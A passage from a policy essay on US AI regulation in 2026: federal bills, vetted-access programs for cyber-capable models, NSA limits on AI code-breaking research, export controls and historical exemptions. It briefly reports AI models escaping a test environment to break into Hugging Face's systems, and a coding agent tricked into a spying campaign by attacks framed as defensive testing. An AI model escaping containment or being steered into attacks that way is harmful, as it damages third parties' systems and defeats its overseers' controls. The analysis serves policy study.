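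In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill.

### The bills of December 2026

How much a federal exemption matters depends partly on whether states can regulate what it exempts. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, and its official summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If Congress had exempted a laboratory with no revenue from a federal duty on those subjects, states could not have imposed their own duty on it.

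Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called that proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Leaving stronger state laws in place makes a badly drafted federal exemption less dangerous, but it also makes companies follow several sets of rules.

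All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they leave a developer free to do:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
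| Limits on the pace of development | None reported | None reported | The regulator can set them |

The EU mostly leaves developers alone until a model reaches the market, whereas the draft SAFE AI Act would regulate research itself. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company could not avoid such an order by saying the work was only research.

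That is a strong power to give one agency. A limit on capabilities could also hold back work on defensive tools, because making a model better at finding flaws for a hospital usually makes it better at finding them for a criminal. If the center exempted defensive work, it would have to tell defenders from attackers, much as export officials had to tell security testers from spies.

The draft also temporarily exempts nearly everyone from most of its requirements. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable because regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards. During those 18 months, a developer could train, use and sell several generations of models under little more than the emergency power and whatever rules its state had passed.

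## Vetted access to restricted AI capabilities

Without waiting for these bills, AI companies train their most capable models to refuse some requests about computer security and biology, then exempt users they have checked. This vetted access works much like the old rules that let approved buyers have strong encryption, except that the company writes the restriction, chooses who is exempt and can change either without asking anyone.

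The two best-known programs are for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 and accepts applications from both individuals and organizations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with organizations Anthropic chose.

### Why models turn defenders away

A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why a model can't easily judge a user's purpose. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that monitor for suspicious activity. The company admits that such restrictions have long hindered good-faith work.

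OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving a user changes what its models will do. OpenAI asked for working code to exploit a publicly known flaw, which a defender might need to test a fix. The standard model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and a practice server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live outside address. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for specialists, agreed to run the code against a live outside address.

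OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than the standard model. The public therefore already had access to a model with most of the same capability, though it refused more requests. A criminal who finds a prompt that gets past those refusals can use that capability without going through the identity checks for approved users.

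### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI now runs the program under the name Daybreak. An individual goes through these steps:

1. The applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, in a region where OpenAI offers the program.
2. The applicant turns on extra account security and registers a physical security key, a small device needed to log in.
3. A contractor, Persona, checks a government ID. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
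4. OpenAI weighs the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could help to improve security more widely.
5. An approved user switches the access on when a request needs it. Otherwise the normal refusals apply.

The physical key protects against theft of a vetted account. Organizations apply separately by describing their security team and planned work, and an administrator then decides which employees get access.

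The tiers have changed several times. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less and could analyze a finished program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the whole program was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but that this model would go first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. By late November, OpenAI listed these levels:

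| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies, governments | Organizations only |
| Main uses | Writing and reviewing secure code | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorized attack simulations, controlled research on flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
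| Specialist cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval. |

An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still face normal refusals on one of OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI says a few individuals have Red access as an exception, but individuals cannot apply for it on their own. This is a significant retreat from the "democratized access" the company promised in April, though it follows OpenAI's stated principle that more powerful tools need stricter vetting.

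Approval covers only systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. The US export exception for hacking tools and the copyright exemption for security research also rely heavily on the owner's consent. A user could lie about having permission, so OpenAI keeps monitoring after approval. It still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems, and compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. It may also limit access for customers who don't let it keep records of their requests. This limit makes sense for catching abuse but is awkward for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality.

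OpenAI's policy plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists what the company can do if risk increases: block more requests, cut a user's quota, require a new login, move the user to a lower tier or remove access. Individuals can also lose approval if they switch off the extra account security.

### Losing access by mistake

In August 2026, some approved individuals lost their access. Several described the problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI blamed a technical issue and told them to verify again. Some then failed the new check, and one user reported being locked out after three attempts.

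The thread is a poor guide to how many people had trouble, since those who regained access had little reason to post, but it does show that rejected users can do little. OpenAI tells users that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks in detail. Applicants for export licenses, by comparison, get a process with deadlines.

OpenAI later apologized and blamed a fault in its verification process. In its notice, it doesn't say whether the fault let in people who should have failed, or mention any misuse. Impostors could get into any program like this, and an ID check on one employee would not necessarily expose a fake company like those former Conti members reportedly set up.

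OpenAI warns approved users that it may still block requests that look offensive or are too ambiguous, and asks them to contact support if it blocks clearly defensive work. During a live attack, a defender may not have time to wait for a reply.

### Who got in first

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview as a whole, instead of making it refuse less for some users, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a public release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organizations with access at about 40. Restricting access is safer than relying on refusals because outsiders have no chance to trick the model, but it also excludes nearly everyone who defends a network.

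In its April plan, OpenAI criticizes this approach, without naming Anthropic, for confining the technology to "a very small number of approved partners". OpenAI was selling a competing product, but the objection is reasonable, since attackers also target networks outside the 40 approved organizations.

OpenAI's early list was also narrow. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up. Eight were banks or other financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and the rest were technology or security companies. None was a hospital or water utility. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for its models, and the first recipients were four security firms.

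### What Glasswing has fixed

The public can measure only part of Glasswing's results. Anthropic reports some of the flaws it finds to the people who maintain open-source software, and publishes a ledger of their status. VulnCheck, a security firm, has counted the entries. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the later ones from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

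| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the still-valid flaws Anthropic had reported, a very low rate. The rate for all findings is 0.6% (217 of 37,966), but that figure is unfair to maintainers because about 30,000 findings had not reached the public ledger, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about.

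In the German analysis *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's claims against Anthropic's data and accepted only some of the criticism. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the fix never appears in the public ledger. These private fixes could easily outnumber the public ones, but outsiders can't tell, so the public count is weak evidence of whether Glasswing as a whole is working.

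It is much better evidence that open-source maintainers can't keep up. Some reports also waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, accepted fewer than half of 34 published reports as real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that most were never worth exploiting.

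These projects are short of people to check and repair code. Giving more organizations a model that finds flaws would probably add to the backlog, unless those organizations also write and test the fixes. The support for maintainers that was dropped from the federal AI bill in July would have addressed the shortage more directly. OpenAI says that Codex Security, which proposes patches as well as finding flaws, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April. That is the company's own count for a different kind of tool, so it can't show which access policy works better.

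### Biology

Biology has smaller programs of the same kind. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its special access program for life-science research offered a less restricted version to vetted customers in fields such as biodefense.

Vetting users is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show a contract from the owner of the network, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an engineered virus might infect. A company can instead check whether a laboratory has a safety committee or is registered to hold dangerous pathogens. Those checks give some evidence of how carefully people there handle samples, but much less of what a scientist will do with written instructions, which are easy to copy and take home. A mistake would also be harder to repair, because a software maker can sometimes patch a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer.

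### Governments as users and reviewers

Governments joined these programs early. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes an April demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber for about 50 federal cyber defenders. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was also arranging access for state governments and the other Five Eyes intelligence partners: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Testing bodies in the United States and Britain received the model to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

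The National Security Agency (NSA) was testing Mythos at the time, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards. The NSA protects some government systems and also spies on foreign ones, so its access to a model isn't necessarily defensive.

The government also reviews models before release. A June 2026 executive order covers voluntary reviews, but officials seem to have gone further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he praises the government's handling of the risk.

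VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain what happened to them. If he is right, calling the system "voluntary" is misleading, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill can't easily ignore a rejection. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

### The cryptography restrictions

In late 2026 the government asked the AI companies to stop some of their own defensive research. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had told the government. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

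Sources told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story, which The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

The public learned of this in a confusing week:

- **November 30:** Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on "post-quantum" encryption, the new kind designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.
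- **December 2:** The NSA urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. A separate government statement that day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- **December 5:** Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in existing encryption.
- **December 6:** Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules.

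Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages made it hard even for security experts to judge the danger. Many people confused the first finding with the second, which is unrelated and still secret. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, and that alarming rumors spread in the absence of this information. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value.

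In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those used internally, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies mentioned neither a pause nor an exemption for vetted defenders. They defended their testing on the grounds that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

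The rules the NSA is considering would go much further. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get the first look at any significant code-breaking discovery. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

There is a good argument for keeping the details of an attack on encryption secret. A software maker can usually fix an ordinary flaw on its own, but if the flaw is in the mathematics of an encryption method, everyone who uses that method has to replace it, which can take years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. Defenders can also start replacing old encryption without knowing how the attack works.

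But they need to know which encryption to replace first. A hospital with a small technical staff can't replace everything at once, and it can't tell from a general warning whether to begin with its patient records or its software updates. The government could probably name the affected standards without revealing the method, although even that would give attackers a hint about where to look.

Clearances seem harder to justify than a temporary pause. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) recounts that security experts told Reuters the plan wasn't workable. The companies employ researchers from many countries, and a clearance rule could bar foreign staff from work they wrote themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Chinese laboratories may find the same weaknesses, and an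 American rule would not stop them. If they are only about three months behind, a long American pause could use up most of the defenders' head start.

### Who should choose the defenders?

In April, OpenAI objected to anyone who would "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research, which he called a special case. The two positions are compatible, but the exception is large. OpenAI also already makes central decisions about its own models, since it sets the criteria, arranges the identity checks and rules on the result.

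The best argument for letting companies decide who gets access is that they can see what users do. An export official rarely learns how a foreign buyer used a hacking tool, while an AI company can notice a suspicious request and cut the user off the same day. But companies have reasons to favor large customers, who bring in more money and are easier to check. OpenAI states that buying its products doesn't guarantee access, but outsiders can't test that claim without figures on who applied and who was refused.

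Governments have intelligence that companies lack, and might recognize a front company that would pass a commercial ID check. But choosing the agency is difficult. VandeHei considers the NSA the only one with the skill and staff to test the top models properly. It also has the clearest conflict of interest, since it may want to use a weakness that everyone else wants fixed. Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". This worry probably isn't new, since the NSA tried to stop federal grants for cryptology research in 1975.

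An independent body could take over part of the vetting. It could set common criteria, hear appeals from rejected applicants and publish the number of approvals and refusals at each company, while the companies went on monitoring their users. It could do this without seeing any secret discoveries. A researcher who lost access through a company's mistake could appeal to the body, and a small security firm wouldn't have to prove itself separately to each AI company. But a single wrong approval could give access to several models at once.

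An independent body would be less useful for a discovery like the one in cryptography, because someone who understands the finding has to decide quickly whom to tell. The government probably has to be involved here, but a civilian agency responsible for protecting networks should have a say alongside the NSA.

### Small organizations and other countries

OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities couldn't run these models themselves. It plans to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients. Its ordinary terms don't let approved users extend Daybreak to outside customers, so these companies need to use a separate partner program.

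TechInformed warns that this shifts much of the risk onto the intermediaries. They often control their clients' computers remotely, using software that criminals already abuse. One industry report attributed 26% of detected threats to the abuse of such tools. An attacker who took over an intermediary with vetted access could get both a more permissive model and a way into hundreds of networks. Intermediaries probably need stricter checks than a bank that tests only its own systems, even though this will slow the help to small clients.

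Access for defenders abroad depends on where they live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its expansion plan refers to "trusted democratic allies and partners". Withholding the most permissive models from hostile governments is sensible, but a rule based on location also excludes hospitals and independent researchers in their countries.

The excluded defenders still benefit when Glasswing leads to a fix in software that everyone uses. But attackers can study a public fix to identify the flaw, then look for systems that haven't installed the fix. A water utility with no access to these models and only one overworked technician is likely to be among the last to install it.

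## How far the record applies to AI

The main vetted-access programs for cybersecurity are less than a year old, so anyone predicting how they will turn out has to rely mostly on older exemptions.

### Ten exemptions compared

| Exemption | Who or what qualifies | Who decides, and when | Limits | Reports | Expiry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption for banks (1998) | Banks in listed countries | Officials review the product before export, then the exporter checks the buyer | Financial business, not voice | None | No date | By 2000 almost any private buyer qualified |
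| Public encryption code (2000) | Code that anyone can get | The programmer, with no review | No knowing exports to embargoed countries | One notice | No date | Officials dropped most notices by 2021 |
| Hacking tools, under License Exception ACE (2022) | Most private buyers, some governments | The exporter, before shipping | No sale if the exporter has reason to expect unauthorized use | Records only | No date | Still in force |
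| Security research under copyright law (2015) | Good-faith tests on the researcher's own devices, or with consent | The researcher, then a court if someone sues | A safe test environment | None | Every three years | Still in force, but officials refused a separate one for AI testing |
| Germs for peaceful work (1975) | Types and quantities the purpose justifies | Each government judges itself | No fixed quantity | Yearly declarations, often missing | No date | The Soviet Union used it to hide a weapons program |
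| Toxic chemicals for permitted work (1997) | Types and quantities the purpose justifies | Each government, then inspectors | One tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals | Declarations to inspectors | No date | Russia destroyed its declared stockpile, but the US says it kept an undeclared program |
| Dangerous germs found in diagnosis | Patients' specimens | The laboratory | Destroy or transfer within seven days of identification | A form for each find | No date | Still in force |
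| Vaccine work and disease surveillance (2017) | The activity itself | The funding agency, before paying | Ordinary safety rules | None to the department's reviewers | No date | Officials had dropped it by 2026 |
| FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data | Searches likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime | FBI staff, then auditors | Approval by a supervisor or lawyer since 2024 | Yearly counts | June 2026, though collection continues | Over 278,000 improper searches, then a steep fall in searches |
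| Sharing data on cyberattacks (2015) | Work with a cybersecurity purpose | The company, then a court if someone sues | Remove known personal information | Inspectors report every two years | December 11, 2026 | Recent audits found no illegal sharing of personal data, but few organizations used the official system |

The worst abuses happened where an exemption depended on purpose and the people claiming it also decided whether they qualified. The Soviet government decided whether its own germ research qualified, and an FBI analyst did the same for a search for political donors. Limits that an outsider can check, such as a seven-day deadline or a one-tonne cap, leave less room for such abuse.

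The record includes counterexamples on both sides. Fake companies reportedly got past one seller's identity check, and Russia apparently kept chemical weapons despite the cap and the inspectors. The FBI's 2021 search for cyberattack victims passed review even though it depended on purpose.

Exemptions also tended to grow when companies could profit from them, as with encryption, and to shrink after scandals, as with the FBI's searches. The law on sharing attack data doesn't fit this pattern. Businesses want it and its audits were clean, but Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time.

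These patterns can't prove causation. There are only ten cases, and they were included because they are prominent, usually as a result of disputes. An exemption that worked for decades without dispute would be easy to miss, and so would one that spies exploited without getting caught. The cases also differ in several ways. The chemical treaty has inspectors and a cap, but a chemical stockpile is also harder to hide than a freezer of germs.

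Research on nuclear precedents has the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of those researchers admit that they are reasoning from a single case and can't know what would have happened under a different policy.

### What vetting has to achieve

A simple calculation shows how accurate vetting needs to be. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real program.

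Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a restricted model, and 1% of them are malicious. Vetting stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, so it admits 5 malicious users and 9,405 legitimate ones. Suppose also that each legitimate user does one unit of good. The program then does more good than harm only if the average admitted malicious user does less than 1,881 units of harm (9,405 ÷ 5).

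| | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users admitted | Most harm per malicious user before the program does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% malicious, no vetting | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 1% malicious, vetting | 5 | 9,405 | 1,881 |
| 5% malicious, no vetting | 500 | 9,500 | 19 |
| 5% malicious, vetting | 25 | 9,025 | 361 |

Vetting multiplies the limit by 19 in both cases because it admits 95% of legitimate applicants and only 5% of malicious ones. But if the exemption attracts malicious applicants until they make up 5% of the pool, the vetted limit falls from 1,881 to 361, and the program becomes much more dangerous even though its checks are as accurate as before.

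Vetting also has to be better than letting everyone in. If 1% of users are malicious, vetting turns away 495 legitimate users to stop 95 malicious ones. This is worthwhile if a malicious user does more than about five times as much harm as a legitimate user does good. Open access is better if the ratio is lower than that, and nobody should get access, even with vetting, if it is above 1,881.

Much ordinary cybercrime probably falls between those limits. Someone who started a pandemic could easily do harm that outweighs the good done by 1,881 biologists, so an error rate that is acceptable for a hacking tool could be dangerously high for a model that designs viruses.

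Defenders could get some help even above the limit. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests that a government or company could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test other organizations' networks. A hospital, for example, would get a list of the weaknesses in its network without using the model.

The calculation leaves out several things:

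- **Shared and stolen accounts.** One approved user can let in several people whom nobody vetted.
- **Repeat applications.** If each malicious applicant could try five times under new names, with a 5% chance each time, about 23 of the 100 would get in. The limit would fall to a little over 400.
- **Skill.** The attackers who get past the checks are probably better at deception than the ones who fail, and may do more harm than average.
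- **People who never apply.** When a legitimate user fixes a flaw in common software, the fix protects people whom attackers would otherwise have harmed. A fair estimate of the good that user does has to include them.
- **Substitutes.** An attacker who can download a nearly equal model loses little by being turned away.

The last point is one reason *Asymmetry by Design* criticizes developers who look only at how people might misuse a model. If attackers can get similar help elsewhere, refusing to help defenders leaves defenders worse off and does little to stop attacks.

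### A hosted model can be withdrawn

A company that hosts a model can log how customers use it, limit that use and cut off a customer, whereas an exporter can't recall a program it has shipped. Exemptions for hosted AI should therefore be easier to enforce than those for encryption were.

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

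Two weeks later, a second letter added a carve-out. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but applied only to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned internationally on July 1 with tighter safeguards. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt defenders.

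Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours, but not selectively. A provider can keep hospitals connected while cutting off other users only if it knows which accounts belong to hospitals before the order arrives. An exemption that officials write afterwards does little to help defenders who have already lost access.

Export law also fits hosted models badly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses it. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. A control on access would go further, but Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order.

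There was also no agreed way to settle the facts. The government said someone had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. War on the Rocks attributes this to the lack of a trusted, standard process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate response.

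### One model, many purposes

The encryption software a bank bought in 1998 had a fairly narrow use. But the same AI model can write a school timetable, repair a hospital's software or break into it, and a request rarely shows which of these the user is working towards.

In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state deceived the company's coding agent by presenting their attacks as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, a few of which the hackers broke into. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign, but the seller of an exported program might never have detected such misuse.

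Safeguards can also block defensive work. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Happe and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, cybersecurity safeguards prevented its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, from helping. The company used an open-weight model instead.

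That was a benefit of open weights, but nobody can log the use of an open-weight model or withdraw it once people are running their own copies. British and American government testers examined one such model, China's Kimi K3, in July 2026. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

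Open weights resemble the encryption programs of the 1990s in that anyone can copy them, but the comparison can make open weights seem safer than they are. The spread of encryption made wiretapping harder while protecting the people who used it, whereas a model that writes exploits can harm people who never use it.

### Which precedents fit?

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt very large AI training runs by controlling the chips. They draw on the nuclear and chemical treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The nuclear treaty has a bargain much like a carve-out: countries accept limits on weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and inspectors check how they use it. The paper acknowledges that this bargain didn't stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons, and that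 Wassenaar has no inspectors and doesn't include China.

The comparison with nuclear material works best for chips because, like uranium, they are physical objects that someone can count. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that nuclear material has no equivalent of trained weights that anyone can copy.

American officials already use chips as a point of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a license for chips going to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Data centers must investigate who their customers are, but confirming what a customer's chips are computing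 is probably harder.

The lesson for AI depends largely on which precedent is used. Woodward and Rogoyski cite encryption, where controls failed because knowledge spread through research papers and free software. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* cites CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, and concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Both can be right, since a machine tool is much harder to copy than a program.

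*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear precedents, partly because AI researchers already know the ideas. It sets aside others, such as the chemical weapons treaty, to keep its argument simple. Choosing precedents this way makes the paper clearer but is a poor way to predict which policy will work. Hatz makes a more modest case for the nuclear comparison, arguing that it can help people recognize approaches that won't work for AI, even where the two technologies differ.

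Critics argue that export controls on AI drive customers away. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny access to it, and Europe, Russia and China paid for their own systems. By the same reasoning, allies will put little trust in an exemption that Washington can cancel at short notice.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that a Chinese company released an open model the day after the June order, promising access without borders. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. The order may have helped the company market its model, but work on the model must have started before the order, and most of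 the growth must have come before June. Happe and colleagues, using OpenRouter's ranking of companies, put the Chinese share at just over 35% in May.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions push people towards tools that nobody monitors. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade controls, but not that the controls achieve nothing. Gomes also expects more users to stay within monitored systems if a restriction comes with a legal alternative, which supports good exemptions rather than an absence of restrictions.

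### Rewriting a sample clause

Suppose a bill restricts AI models that can break into computers, then adds: "This Act does not apply to defensive cybersecurity research."

The clause exempts anyone who can plausibly describe their work as defensive research, including a company that trains a model to write exploits "to study defenses". The exemption covers the whole act, including any duty to report that someone has stolen the model. Users decide for themselves whether they qualify. The clause sets no limits, requires no reports and has no expiry date, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the user intended before misuse could be punished.

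Happe and colleagues recommend that future export controls include explicit research exemptions, define the controlled items narrowly and involve security researchers in the drafting. A tighter version of the clause might read:

1. A provider may give an approved defender hosted access to restricted cybersecurity capabilities for up to 12 months.
2. The defender may use them only on systems it owns, systems whose owner has agreed in writing, and isolated copies of software it obtained lawfully.
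3. The defender must promptly report new flaws to the people responsible for fixing them. It may not share working exploits with anyone else until a fix is available or 90 days have passed.
4. The provider must keep logs for a year and suspend any account it reasonably suspects of breaking these terms.
5. The regulator must decide applications within ten working days, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. A defender whose own systems are under attack gets access immediately, and the regulator reviews the case within three days.
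6. All other duties under the act still apply, including those on reporting thefts and publishing weights.
7. Anyone who knowingly breaks these terms loses access and is liable to a fine.
8. The regulator must publish yearly figures on approvals, refusals and misuse. This section expires after four years, but existing approvals run their full term.

Most of these conditions depend on checkable facts, such as who owns a system or when a report arrived. The emergency route is the easiest to abuse, because an attacker could stage a break-in on its own network to get three days of access.

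The extra safety would come with drawbacks for legitimate users. Researchers who test live services without permission would not benefit, and security firms would have to tell clients that someone else is keeping logs of their work. The 90-day rule could stop defenders from sharing an exploit they need to test their own systems, so it should probably have an exception for flaws that criminals are already using.

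Because the clause covers only hosted access, it wouldn't help academics who need the weights to study how a model's safeguards work. Approved defenders would also depend on the provider and could lose access overnight if the government issued another order like the one in June.

Some defenders would give up because of the paperwork. If the new conditions kept out 20% of the legitimate applicants in the earlier calculation instead of 5%, the program would lose another 1,485 of them. The limit would fall only from 1,881 to 1,584, so a regulator who watched only the limit would hardly notice the loss.
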